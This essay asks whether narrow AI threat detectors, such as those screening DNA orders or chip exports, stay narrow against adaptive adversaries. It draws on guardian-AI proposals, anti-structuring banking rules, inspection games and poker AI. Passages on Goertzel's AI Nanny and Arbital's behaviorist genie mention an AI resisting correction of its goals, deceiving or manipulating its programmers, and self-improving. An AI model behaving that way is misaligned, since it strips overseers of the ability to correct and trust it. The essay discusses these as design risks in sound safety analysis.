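# Can a Threat-Detection AI Stay Narrow When Its Adversaries Adapt?

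## What a narrow guardian AI is and whom it faces

A guardian AI is an AI system meant to prevent a class of catastrophe, such as the release of an engineered pathogen. Some proposals describe a single system, more intelligent than any human, that monitors the whole world. Others describe a set of small systems that each handle one threat. For example, one system checks orders for synthetic DNA, another checks shipments of computer chips, and neither could do the other's task. A narrow guardian AI is one of these small systems.

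The working part of a narrow guardian is usually a detector, a system that examines cases (orders, shipments, transactions) and flags possible violations. In some designs a person then reads the file and decides; in others the system itself holds the shipment. Someone therefore has to write a mandate, which states which threat the system may look for and what it may do about it. "Flag any order that contains a sequence on this list and send it to the biosecurity officer" would be a short but usable mandate. "Prevent bioterrorism" would leave nearly everything open, including whether the system may investigate people who have never ordered anything.

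### Task scope, capability scope and authority

People call a system narrow because of either its task scope or its capability scope, which can differ widely. Task scope is the range of tasks its operators assign to it. Capability scope is the range of tasks it could perform if someone asked it to or adapted it.

An office might use a large language model to sort incoming mail into complaints, invoices and job applications. The model is general-purpose, meaning that its developer trained it on broad data and that it can do many tasks. Its task scope in this office is one clerical chore, but its capability scope is much wider. Given only a different instruction, the same model could write software, translate a contract or draft a fraudulent letter. A chess program's task scope and capability scope match. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) writes in *Keep the Future Human* that a top program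 may play moves that no human could predict, but it "will not generally do anything but play chess".

The word "adapted" needs a limit, because otherwise the definition would credit a system with abilities it could gain only by being rebuilt. An engineer could wipe a chess program's neural network and retrain it on X-ray images, but nobody would count radiology among the chess program's abilities. A reasonable reading is that adaptation counts when it takes much less work than building a new system, as with a new instruction, access to a tool, or a modest amount of further training. Aguirre draws a similar line. He defines narrow AI as needing retraining for new tasks, and general-purpose AI as able to perform many tasks that nobody explicitly trained it for and to pick up others while in use.

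Authority is the data a system may read and the actions it may take, and it can vary while both scopes stay fixed. The mail sorter might have permission to read one inbox and move messages between folders. The same model, doing the same sorting, might instead have the password to the company's whole archive and the right to delete from it, so a mistake or a break-in would do far more damage. Authority is also the easiest of the three to set in a specification, because ordinary access controls can enforce it from outside the model. Capability scope is harder to set, since even the developers may not know it. Aguirre's example is GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI trained to generate text and that turned out to have many abilities its trainers neither predicted nor intended.

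That example suggests that training a system on a narrow task may not produce a narrow system. Some people have called language models narrow because their training consists largely of predicting the next word. Aguirre thinks this is misleading, because predicting text well takes so many different abilities that training on it produces a general system. Driving is a milder case. It is nominally one task, and fairly small AI systems can do it fairly reliably, but he notes that the reliability people demand of a car on a public road takes extensive knowledge of the world. We can't tell from the mandate whether spotting a dangerous DNA order is more like chess or more like driving.

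### From the AI Nanny to the AI police

The idea of a deliberately limited guardian AI predates today's language models. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) worried about the Singularity, the point at which technology, especially AI, advances so fast that nobody can foresee the result. He argued that halting technical progress is impractical, that progress lets small groups do increasing damage with less money and education, and that humans are losing the ability to monitor it all. He proposed building an AI guardian to keep these dangers in check while people worked out what kind of Singularity they wanted.

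Goertzel's AI Nanny would have general intelligence somewhat above the human level, perhaps "as far above humans as humans are above apes". It would be connected to surveillance systems worldwide and control a massive contingent of robots. Its designers would give it goals that include preventing technologies that threaten its work, and strong inhibitions against changing those goals, rapidly altering its own intelligence or doing things that a strong majority of humans would oppose. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI. His later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, still describes a "mildly superhuman" system, though it also allows for one that prevents the Singularity permanently. The proposal limits the Nanny's term of office and self-improvement but leaves its task scope, capability scope and authority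 about as wide as they could be.

Goertzel's case also depends on a Nanny being significantly easier to build than an AI that would probably bring about a good Singularity outright. He was comparing it with Friendly AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for a vastly superhuman system that keeps its human-friendly goals even while it rewrites itself. Goertzel thought that a Nanny would avoid the worst of the difficulty of keeping those goals, because it does not radically rewrite itself. According to the Nanny AI entry on the discussion site LessWrong, however, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI.

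Goertzel's own list illustrates this. Inhibiting self-modification removes one difficulty, but somebody still has to state goals for a system more intelligent than its makers, and a system that resists changes to its goals will also resist the correction of mistakes in them. Goertzel granted that this was "a tough problem, without a perfect solution". He proposed giving the Nanny a further goal of staying open-minded about whether it had misread the others. He admitted that it could misread that goal too, which concedes much of his critics' conclusion.

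In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Alexey Turchin argued that the guardian should not be superintelligent, because a superintelligent guardian would bring back all the old control problems. It would instead have limited intelligence and get its power from access to large amounts of data and other resources. His favourite precedent is the cryptographic bombe, an electromechanical machine that Alan Turing built in the Second World War only to generate and test hypotheses about the German Enigma cipher. It gave the Allies a great advantage in information. Among modern systems, Turchin pointed to criminal-analysis software like Palantir's, which combines mass surveillance with a search for patterns. He expected the secret service of a nuclear superpower to build the decisive version, use it to gain global power, and then run a worldwide "AI police" that would stop the creation of dangerous AI and most other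 threats to human survival. He called this solution "dangerous but realistic".

Turchin's guardian is narrow in its abilities but has almost unlimited authority, so it answers Muehlhauser and Salamon while doing little to make the world safer from whoever owns the machine. The AI police must also predict what people will do in order to stop terrorists and other bad actors before they act, and human behaviour is an awkward subject for a narrow AI because it is about as broad as any. Turchin accordingly lists simulations of the world and its people, built to forecast behaviour, among his types of narrow AI. Yet when he discusses nuclear strategy, he thinks a perfect model of the world is unlikely without artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work. This is no contradiction, because a police system can manage with an imperfect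 model. But he leaves open how good the model would have to be, which matters a great deal once the people under observation try to be unpredictable.

### Why anyone wants the guardian to be narrow

Aguirre gives the most useful account of the benefits of narrowness because he separates it from autonomy and intelligence, which people often confuse with it. He defines autonomy as independence of action, generality as breadth of scope and adaptability, and intelligence as competence at cognitive tasks. A self-driving car has a lot of autonomy and little generality. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, is extremely competent, narrow and easy to control. A passive "oracle" that answers questions on any subject but takes no action would be general and intelligent without being autonomous. Aguirre thinks the danger is most acute when all three properties are high, and he wants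 developers of such systems to face strict liability. Ordinary fault-based liability would apply where one of the properties is missing or demonstrably under control.

Generality corresponds closely to capability scope. Autonomy overlaps with authority but differs from it, since a system may act without supervision on a trivial matter, or have access to a nation's tax records but act only when a clerk tells it to. Intelligence has no counterpart among the scopes, so a narrow detector can in principle be better than any human at its one job. Supporters of narrow guardians have in mind systems like AlphaFold, which DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins. By Aguirre's figures, training AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4.

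The simplest reason to want a narrow guardian is that it has fewer dangerous abilities to lose control of. Thieves who copy a detector that can only score shipping records gain only that ability, not the others that come with a general-purpose model doing the same job. Biology is an exception. Aguirre remarks that an expert virology system should probably face stricter regulation even if it is narrow and passive, and a detector that knows in detail what makes a sequence dangerous holds some of the same knowledge.

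Narrow systems are also easier to check. Aguirre distinguishes a system's scope (the domains in which it works), its behaviour (the sorts of things it does) and its results (the particular outputs). Only the results are hard to predict in a narrow system, while all three are hard to predict in a general one. A tester checking a detector of suspicious orders can collect good and bad orders and count the detector's errors. The count may be misleading if the collection is poor, but the tester at least knows what to collect. A tester who has to establish that a general-purpose model will do nothing harmful has no comparable set of cases to collect.

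Goertzel's Nanny would also concentrate power by putting surveillance, robots and the final say over new technology in one system. Several guardians with separate mandates, answering to separate institutions, would divide that power, so a failure or coup in one would not spread to the rest. But this benefit comes from dividing authority, which narrowing a system's abilities does not guarantee. Turchin's AI police would be narrow in ability and still amount to what he calls a "global surveillance state". A specification that limits what the system can do but not what it may read therefore secures only the smaller part of the benefit.

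Aguirre cautions that pushing hard on any one of the three properties tends to raise the others, which is a reason not to take any of this for granted. He does not measure this tendency, and AlphaFold and AlphaGo are exceptions to it. However, both work on problems that stay fixed. Proteins do not change how they fold in response to a prediction, and the rules of Go do not change.

### The adaptive adversary and the two cases

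A guardian AI faces adaptive adversaries, people who observe or guess how detection works and change their methods to avoid it. They don't need to be brilliant or have inside information, because both refused and accepted orders give them evidence about what the detector looks for. By contrast, inspecting a pipeline for cracks doesn't influence where the next crack appears.

This report uses two cases throughout. In the first, companies that make synthetic DNA to order must recognise when a customer is trying to obtain the makings of a dangerous pathogen. In the second, governments that restrict the sale of advanced AI chips must recognise when a shipment is headed to a buyer barred from having them.

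Both controls appear in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposes treating advanced AI as a matter of national security. It presents the existing practice of screening DNA orders as a model for AI companies that need to keep malicious users away from their systems. It recommends that governments build up control of chips through licences, tracked inventories, inspections and chips that can report their own location, much as states keep track of enriched uranium. The opponents in both cases are chiefly "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. The proposal does not assign either job to a narrow AI system, but it describes the work that such a system would take over or assist, from noticing suspicious shipments to checking who a customer is.

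Hendrycks and colleagues also divide chip-security problems into tame and wicked ones. A tame problem has clear boundaries and a clear test of success, while a wicked one is open-ended and each attempted solution can create new difficulties. They class adding a location feature to a chip's built-in software as tame. They class enforcing export rules, reporting suspicious shipments to allies and verifying that obsolete chips are out of use as wicked, and expect such problems to demand continual adaptation. A chip detector's mandate can be as short as the location feature's, but its work would still be mostly wicked because smugglers can read the export rules and adapt to them.

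## The argument that evasion forces detectors to become general

One objection to narrow guardians is that a detector that keeps up with people like these smugglers must itself become a broad system. Parts of the argument appear in writing about AI safety and in the rules that financial regulators have made against evasion. The numbered version here is a reconstruction from those parts:

1. Adversaries adapt to any fixed test.
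2. The ways to evade a test have no natural boundary, so nobody can list them all in advance.
3. Recognising a new way to evade requires a model of what people want and how they plan.
4. The ability to model people like this is not specific to one threat.
5. So an effective detector is broadly capable, whatever its mandate says.

Each premise rules out an easier solution. If adversaries did not adapt, engineers could fit the detector to last year's cases and leave it alone. If the evasions were few, engineers could list them, but under premise 2 the adversary has an open action set, meaning it can invent moves that the defender has not listed. If new evasions looked odd enough on their own, a statistical test could find them without an adversary model, which represents what the adversary wants, knows and will probably do next. If understanding smugglers were a separate skill from understanding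 everyone else, a detector could become very good at it and stay narrow.

Premise 1 is the easiest to illustrate. In October 2025 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, cut the Huione Group off from the American financial system for laundering at least $4 billion. Successor companies tried to get round the ban, and FinCEN acted again in June 2026, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Director's Congressional Testimony Signals a New Era for BSA/AML Compliance* (2026). But a ban on a named company is about as fixed as a test can be, and anyone could predict that the owners would try another name without a deep theory of human nature, so the later premises need a harder example.

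### From a cash threshold to a judgement of intent

US banks must file a currency transaction report with FinCEN when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one business day. The report is routine and does not imply a crime, but some people try to avoid it, usually by keeping each deposit small, which is called structuring. Over decades, banks and regulators have developed responses that range from simple arithmetic to judgements about a person's intent.

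Suppose a bank's detector checks each cash deposit separately, comparing only the amount with $10,000. This requires no knowledge of people, but someone with $27,000 can defeat the detector by making three deposits of $9,000 in one afternoon.

The actual rule adds up each customer's cash for the day, which catches those three deposits. The detector still only has to add, but it must now identify whose money it is, even when someone else brings it to the counter. In 1989 the Treasury Department changed its rules to make clear that anyone handling cash for someone else must name that person in the report. The depositor can respond by spreading the three deposits over three days. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005) explains that the bank does not add such deposits together for the cash report, but that they still count as structuring if the customer spaced them out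 to avoid the report.

A weekly total would flag the three deposits, but it would also flag a shop that banks $5,500 of takings every business day, or $27,500 a week. The detector would then rank an honest business as more suspicious than the person evading the report. Past behaviour can separate them if the shop has banked similar sums for years. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury is considering higher reporting thresholds and may take into account how long a bank has known a customer. The length of that relationship would be useful evidence and easy to obtain, but a launderer can acquire a long history by buying the shop.

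Alternatively, three friends could deposit $9,000 each at different branches or banks. To add these deposits up to $27,000, the detector has to connect the friends through shared addresses, telephone numbers or companies. Banks already hold some of this information because they must identify everyone who owns 25% or more of a company customer, and one person who controls it, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule* (2026). However, they may rely on what the customer tells them about its owners unless they have reason to doubt it. Other links are physical. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the manual that American bank examiners use, describes money orders with consecutive serial numbers and the same handwriting, which suggest that somebody split the cash before coming to the bank.

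Connecting people also produces many coincidences. A bank with a million customers has about 500 billion possible pairs, so a coincidence with a one-in-a-million chance for each pair will turn up about 500,000 times. The detector therefore needs some knowledge of how people live, for example that flatmates share an address and relatives often work for the same small firm. Engineers can write much of this down as rules. The detector's reasoning has also changed, because it now looks for a group that behaves like one depositor.

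The bank ultimately has to judge intent, because Congress made purpose part of the offence. The section of the U.S. Code titled *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* forbids people to arrange cash transactions "for the purpose of evading" the reports. Two customers can therefore make identical deposits and only one commit a crime. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases, according to FindLaw's text of the section. FFIEC gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday. Examiners suggest that the bank look at the account's history and other information about the customer rather than assume structuring. In FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), the bureau and the bank regulators confirm that deposits near $10,000 do not by themselves oblige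 a bank to report suspicious activity. The bank must report them only if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer designed them to avoid the cash report.

Some invented numbers show why flagging the pattern alone works so badly. Suppose that one customer in 1,000 is structuring, that half of those customers make repeated deposits just under the threshold, and that one honest customer in 100 does the same. Among 100,000 customers, a detector that flags the pattern will flag 50 who are structuring and 999 who are not, so about one flag in 21 is correct. To judge intent better, it has to account for honest people's reasons for making such deposits, which takes at least as much information about ordinary customers as about criminals. For example, a shop owner might go to the bank before the till reaches $10,000 because the shop's insurance covers only that much cash on the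 premises.

The false alarms cost money. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance* recounts a speech in which Treasury under secretary John Hurley called the time and expense of filing structuring reports on legitimate businesses inefficient and unnecessary.

The banking rules support premise 2 quite well. FinCEN's definition of structuring covers people who act alone or together, in any amount, on one or more days, at one or more institutions and "in any manner". The regulators give examples of splitting but add that the definition is not limited to them, as one would expect if they thought they could not list every method.

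They support premise 3 less well. The bank has to judge whether a customer is avoiding a report, which is a much narrower question than what the customer is doing in general. Congress narrowed the detector's job considerably by making the evasion itself an offence. Structuring is a crime even when the money is legal, as El Cronista's *Banks automatically report banking transactions that exceed this amount in cash* points out, so the detector need not work out where the cash came from. "Reason to suspect" is also a lower standard than proof, and investigators can take the case from there.

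A fixed threshold can be useful even when people know how to evade it. FinCEN has ordered money services businesses, such as cheque cashers, in some areas near the Mexican border to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. According to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026), the bureau also encourages them to report customers who seem to be staying under $1,000, so the same evasion has started again at the lower threshold. But moving $27,000 without a cash report now takes at least 28 transactions instead of three. This makes more work for launderers and gives clerks more chances to notice them, without requiring any new understanding of the people involved.

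### Wider data, wider knowledge and general problem-solving

"Broadly capable" could mean that the detector needs wider data, needs wider knowledge of people, or becomes a general problem-solver. The ladder gives good evidence that detectors need wider data, some evidence that they need wider knowledge of people, and hardly any that they become general problem-solvers.

The need for wider data follows from premise 1 and a weak form of premise 2. It requires only that adversaries adapt and that some of their new methods spread the evidence over records the detector does not read. If three friends use three banks, a program could catch them by adding up the amounts, provided it had all three banks' records and information that the friends were acting together. The detector would need more authority, but its capability scope would hardly change. This is still a serious drawback, because a designer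 who keeps the detector simple by giving it more and more records is moving towards the surveillance state that Turchin described.

The conclusion that a detector needs wider knowledge of people depends on premises 1, 2 and 3. Premise 2 has to hold in full, because if the evasions formed a closed list, analysts could do the thinking about people once and give the detector a set of rules. Premise 4 is unnecessary. Knowledge of how shops bank their takings, when families pool their savings and what insurers demand would be wide compared with a single threshold, but almost useless for judging an order of synthetic DNA.

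The detector becomes a general problem-solver only if all four premises hold, but even together they are not enough. Premise 4 is that the ability to model people carries over from one threat to another. A system with this ability might catch tax cheats and chip smugglers as well as money launderers, but that does not mean it could write software or design a protein. The missing premise is that a system can anticipate a planner only if it could have made the plan itself.

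The missing premise is partly true. A customs officer who knows no chemistry will struggle to foresee how a chemist might disguise a shipment, and an adversary with an open action set can draw on any field. But recognising a plan is often easier than inventing one. A bank clerk can notice that forty money orders have consecutive numbers without being able to set up a laundering operation. A detector also sees the evidence after the adversary has acted, which rules out most of the possibilities the adversary had to consider. The engineer Eric Drexler distinguishes broad knowledge from a broad task, so even a detector that needed some chemistry would not have to pursue goals in chemistry.

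The claim that a detector able to model people can also solve problems in general therefore needs its own evidence, which could come from testing the detector on unrelated tasks. No amount of evidence that adversaries evade detectors would establish that claim.

### The behaviorist genie

Some AI safety researchers have considered forbidding an AI system to acquire the ability that premise 3 requires. *Behaviorist genie*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, describes Yudkowsky's idea of an AI that models minds in no more detail than an approved class of models allows. "Genie" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out limited orders from its users. "Behaviorist" refers to psychologists like B. F. Skinner, in whose day respectable scientists avoided discussing the mind's inner details. The genie could understand physical objects and technology extremely well,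 perhaps well enough to invent nanotechnology, while having only a crude picture of the people who gave it orders.

Arbital lists four dangers that the restriction might reduce. An AI that modelled a person in enough detail might create a model that was sapient and could be wronged, which Yudkowsky calls mindcrime. It might deceive or manipulate its programmers. It might use its understanding of minds to improve its own, and then repeat the process. It might also model hostile superintelligences far away in the universe and, if carelessly designed, could fall under their influence. The article does not claim that the restriction alone would make an AI safe, since most of the other work of making a genie obedient and correctable would remain.

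A guardian against human adversaries has to do much of what the genie is forbidden to do. The article covers tasks in technology but not policing, so this conflict is an inference from the definition. The conflict affects some parts of a guardian's work more than others. A behaviorist genie might be excellent at judging whether a DNA sequence could help to build a pathogen, since that is mostly a question about matter, but whether the customer is lying about the purpose of the order is a question about a mind.

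One of the article's design requirements for the restriction is that the designers know every time the AI tries to model a human, "including modeling something else that was partially affected by humans". That would cover every bank deposit, DNA order and customs form. Human monitors could approve each new subject before the AI modelled it, but the article warns that this would take a lot of vigilance, especially if the AI proposed a new human subject every second.

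More fundamentally, the restriction is hard to enforce because facts are connected. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Epistemic exclusion*, discusses the more general idea of making an AI that does not model some part of reality, or models it only crudely. He asks how one could build an AI that predicts everything else very well but does not model what is in your basement or try to find out. The contents of the basement affect the electricity bill, the smell in the hall and what you buy at the hardware shop. An AI under pressure to predict all of these might construct something that was not technically a model of the basement but did the same job. His mathematical example is an AI that must never know whether 333 is a prime number. Its designers would have to worry about someone asking it to multiply 3 by 100 + 10 + 1, because the answer shows that 333 is not prime.

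A bank could have this problem without building anything superhuman. Suppose its engineers forbid the detector to represent a customer's intentions but train it to predict which accounts investigators will later confirm as structuring. Intention separates the confirmed cases from the innocent ones, so training rewards any internal quantity that tracks it. The detector may learn a score for "customer is avoiding the report" under a less informative name. Removing an "intent" column from the data would not prevent this.

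Yudkowsky notes, however, that most practical reasons for excluding a subject require only a good enough exclusion, which may not mean predicting everything else perfectly while knowing nothing about the forbidden subject. The genie's definition also permits approved models of minds. A bank's approved model could describe a depositor who wants to avoid reports, knows the threshold, and can split cash by amount, day, person and branch. An engineer could write this model on one page, and it would account for most of the evasions on the ladder. It would miss a launderer who buys a shop, because it doesn't include that option. How badly the genie's restriction conflicts with guarding against people therefore depends on how often adversaries do things the approved model doesn't cover, which is the subject of premise 2.

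A later forum post, *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, accepts that exclusion is logically possible but considers it less practical than making the AI resistant to manipulation by the minds it thinks about. The post is about distant superintelligences, and a bank detector has more ordinary opponents, but its designers face the same choice between keeping the system ignorant and making it robust.

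### Christiano's objection to the restriction

A comment under the genie article dismisses the idea as too improbable to be worth thinking about until more urgent problems run out. The comment is unnamed in one copy of Arbital, but an archived copy attributes it to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. He would find it shocking if people accepted such a massive loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. He thinks this would happen only if every reasonable approach to controlling AI had failed and the world was very well coordinated, or had been taken over by a well-coordinated group. He also doubts that the restriction makes control much easier. If developers had an AI more or less under control but got into trouble once it started thinking about people, he would consider this a "super scary bug that indicates something deeply wrong" and would expect it to cause harm one way or another.

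For a guardian that must judge people, the loss of usefulness is probably worse than Christiano supposed, because the restriction removes part of the job. The loss would be small for a detector that examines only DNA sequences. His doubt about the gain in safety applies less well here, because he was thinking of an AI so capable that its developers fear losing control of it. Even if a bank detector has no bugs, its designer has more ordinary reasons to leave out a detailed model of people, such as limiting what a thief could do with a stolen copy or what a government could do with the original.

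An exchange under Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, apparently between Christiano and Yudkowsky, bears more directly on premise 4. Christiano doubts that an AI could really carry out instructions unless it could predict its user about as well as a system that guesses the instructions for itself. Yudkowsky replies that an AI could make a burrito without being able to predict what humans would think about the long-term effect of AI burrito-making on society. He expects some parts of what people want to be much easier to learn than others. Christiano accepts that some predictions about humans are already feasible, while others will stay out of reach until humans are obsolete.

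They disagree about how much prediction an obedient AI needs, but neither treats predicting people as a single ability that a system either has or lacks. This weakens premise 4. A detector could predict very well how people split cash deposits without being any good at predicting whom they will marry.

### Questions for the designer of a detector

The argument could fail at several points, and the designer of a particular detector can check most of them before choosing a model.

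- Can adversaries try again and see what happened? Premise 1 depends on feedback. A detector that sends a silent report gives away less than one that refuses the deposit at the counter, and a failed attempt costs more when it can lead to prison. Random inspection also weakens the premise, because knowing the rules no longer tells an adversary which cases will escape examination.

- Does every route to the harm pass through something the detector can observe? FFIEC notes that schemes to turn criminal cash into respectable-looking accounts will probably involve structuring unless somebody smuggles the cash abroad or mixes it with a legitimate business's deposits. If the routes are this few, the designer can guard each of them without listing every trick that people might use along the way.

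- What would have exposed the cases that the current detector missed? For each one, the designer can record whether the missing item was another record, a fact about how people normally behave, or a guess about what this person was planning. If most of the misses needed only another record, premise 3 is doing little work, and the real decision is about authority.

- How small an adversary model will do? The designer can write down the simplest model that accounts for the known evasions and then try it on evasions that people discovered afterwards. A model that keeps working and applies only to cash deposits is evidence against premise 4. If each new case forces the designer to add another area of human life, the argument is gaining ground.

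- Does the understanding of people have to be inside the detector? A simple program can select unusual accounts for compliance officers, who know a great deal about people already. This keeps the program narrow as long as the officers can get through the cases and the program selects the right ones. A new evasion that looks completely ordinary will never reach them.

- How many misses can the mandate tolerate? "Effective" in the argument's conclusion has no fixed meaning. A bank can let some launderers through and still do useful work by making laundering slow and expensive. A DNA company has much less room for error, because a single missed order might supply what someone needs to start a pandemic.

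## Choosing whether the detector must model its adversary

According to premise 3, a detector cannot recognise a new kind of evasion without a model of what people want and how they plan. A designer who accepts this will try to build a detector that predicts its adversary. But the detector could follow a strategy that works tolerably well whatever the adversary does, or a government could limit what the adversary can physically do, so that the adversary's plans matter less.

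### The inspection game

In an inspection game, one player decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to check. Neither sees the other's choice in advance. Game theorists began to study such games in the 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to monitor arms control agreements. Suppose that a violator gains *b* if the inspector misses the violation and loses *f* if the inspector catches it. The inspector examines a random fraction *p* of cases, and an examination recognises a violation with probability *d*. The inspector therefore catches a violation with probability *pd*, and the violator's average gain is

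(1 − *pd*)*b* − *pdf*

Violation stops paying when this falls to zero, which happens when

*p* = *b* / (*d*(*b* + *f*))

*Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) gives the same formula in different notation for a game in which the violator also has a legal income, which cancels out.

Suppose a smuggler makes 1 unit from a successful shipment and loses 9 when an inspector catches one. If an examination always recognises contraband, the inspector can remove the expected profit by opening 10% of shipments. If it recognises contraband only half the time, the inspector has to open 20%. If it recognises contraband 10% of the time (*d* = 0.1), the inspector has to open every shipment. Below that, the smuggler profits on average even if the inspector opens everything.

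The inspector in this example doesn't have to predict which shipment holds the contraband. Because the choice is random, a cunning smuggler is no better at avoiding inspection than a careless one. But the inspector must still recognise contraband on opening the crate. Disguise lowers *d*, and random selection doesn't raise it. The inspection game is therefore a good answer to premise 3 if the premise is about where an adversary will strike, but not if it is about what a violation looks like, because the game assumes a value for *d*.

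The inspector also has to know something about the violator's motives. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) points out that each player's rate in equilibrium depends entirely on the other player's payoffs. To set *p*, the inspector needs the ratio of *b* to *f*. This ratio is a one-number model of the adversary, and an official could estimate it for smugglers from market prices and prison sentences.

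It is much harder to estimate for someone planning mass murder, but a terrorist who expects to die anyway probably has little to lose from capture. With *b* = 9 and *f* = 1, the inspector must examine 90% of cases to deter him even when recognition is perfect, and no inspection rate is enough once *d* falls below 0.9. A guardian against such people can't rely on deterrence and has to stop the attempts, and it stops each attempt with probability *pd*. How much protection this gives depends on how many successes the adversary needs. If *pd* is 10%, someone who needs one shipment gets it through 90% of the time. Someone who needs 20 shipments, and whose scheme ends with the first capture, completes them all only about 12% of the time.

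Random selection is most useful when an examination takes an expert an afternoon or requires a visit to a warehouse. Software can compare every DNA order with a list, so *p* is already 1 and everything depends on *d*. A designer who proposes randomness as the answer to evasion should therefore say which step is random, such as the choice of orders that a biologist reads in full.

The threshold also assumes that the inspector keeps inspecting after the violations stop. But an inspector who never finds anything would save money by stopping, and violators would then come back. In Kolokoltsov and colleagues' model, the inspector receives the violator's fine and suffers a loss equal to the violator's profit. Unless the inspector is committed to inspecting, the equilibrium still contains violations, at a rate of *c*/(*d*(*b* + *f*)), where *c* is the cost of an inspection. With *c* = 0.5 and the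 smuggler's payoffs from above, 5% of people violate when *d* = 1 and 10% when *d* = 0.5. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes a remedy called leadership, in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. Software suits this role because nobody has to decide each day whether to inspect, although a manager can still cut its budget after a quiet year.

Longer games show how little an inspector may need to know about the violator's plans. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) considers an inspector who has fewer inspections than days. The violator can watch every visit and may violate more than once. His example is a series of thefts of nuclear material, where the most valuable theft may be the one that completes a bomb. If there are four days and one inspection, and the penalty for an attempted theft equals its value, the inspector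 should visit on the first day with probability 1/5. If the inspection is still unused, this probability rises to 1/4 on the second day, 1/3 on the third, and 1 on the last.

These probabilities are the same whether the thief plans one theft or three, whatever each theft is worth, and even if thefts have already happened without the inspector's knowledge. If the inspector can commit to the schedule, the thief does better to obey the law as long as an inspection remains. But the result assumes that the penalty is a fixed multiple of what the theft would have earned, and that an inspection always recognises a theft under way, which it may not do if the thief disguises the theft.

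### Choosing a test when the violator chooses the method

Game theory can give some help with recognition as well. Kolokoltsov and colleagues summarise a version of the game, by Avenhaus and colleagues, in which the violator chooses a method of violation and the inspector chooses a test. The inspector first fixes an acceptable rate of false alarms, α. Among the tests with that rate, the inspector then picks the one with the lowest chance of missing the method that is hardest for it to detect:

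β(α) = min over tests δ of max over methods ω of β(δ, ω)

Here β(δ, ω) is the chance that test δ misses method ω. This is a minimax strategy, meaning that no other strategy has a better worst result across everything the opponent could do. The inspector need not guess which method the violator prefers, because the inspector plans for the most damaging one. Computer scientists study similar contests, such as those between spammers and spam filters, under the name adversarial classification.

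This example uses invented numbers to show what a bank can gain from a minimax strategy. Test A is good at detecting cash that one person deposits over several days, while test B is good at detecting cash that several friends deposit. Both raise the same number of false alarms, and the bank can run only one of them on each account.

| Share of violations that the bank catches | Spread over days | Spread over friends | Buy a shop |
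|---|---|---|---|
| Test A on every account | 90% | 20% | 5% |
| Test B on every account | 30% | 80% | 5% |
| Test A on a random 5/12 of accounts, test B on the rest | 55% | 55% | 5% |

If the bank always uses test A, launderers will recruit friends and the bank will catch 20% of the launderers. If it always uses test B, they will spread the deposits over days and it will catch 30%. If it chooses between the tests at random for each account, it will catch 55% whichever of these two methods launderers use, as long as they can't find out which test applies to their own account. That is nearly double the bank's worst result with test B alone, and the bank doesn't need to know anything more about launderers to achieve it.

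The minimax calculation found the mixture for only two methods, however. With *b* = 1, *f* = 9 and a *d* of 55%, the bank can make laundering unprofitable by examining about 18% of accounts. If a launderer buys a shop instead, *d* falls to 5%, which is below the 10% threshold, so even examining every account would not be enough. The calculation did not reveal this because nobody had entered the shop as a method.

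### Poker and Diplomacy

The best evidence that a system can beat skilled people without a general model of people comes from poker. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm) describes Libratus, a program that plays two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in this game and were competing for a $200,000 prize pool. It beat each of them, winning an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand (a big blind is a compulsory opening bet).

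The full game has about 10<sup>161</sup> decision points, so no computer could work through it even once. Libratus began with a simplified game that grouped similar hands together and allowed only certain bet sizes. It played this game against itself, kept a running total, called regret, of how much better each action would have done than its average play at that point, and chose actions with higher regret more often. As the number of games grows, the average strategy approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. During the match, Libratus followed the resulting strategy early in each hand and computed a more detailed one for the later part as it played.

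In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, an equilibrium strategy is also a minimax strategy. A player who follows it will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does, provided the players alternate seats. Earlier programmers had often tried to model an opponent and exploit that person's mistakes. Brown and Sandholm mostly avoided this, because a program that departs from equilibrium to exploit mistakes usually becomes exploitable itself.

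In smaller forms of poker, Brown and Sandholm measured how much more each version of their program would lose to a worst-case opponent than perfect play would. An older technique solved the end of a hand by assuming that the opponent had been following the program's own blueprint, while a safer one made sure that the opponent could gain nothing by departing from it. In one small game, the blueprint alone lost 91 thousandths of a big blind per hand, the safe technique lost 23, and the technique that assumed a predictable opponent lost only 6. In a larger game, the blueprint lost 41 and the safe technique lost 10, but the technique that assumed a predictable opponent lost 397. A very simple adversary model was therefore the best choice in one game and far worse than no model in the other.

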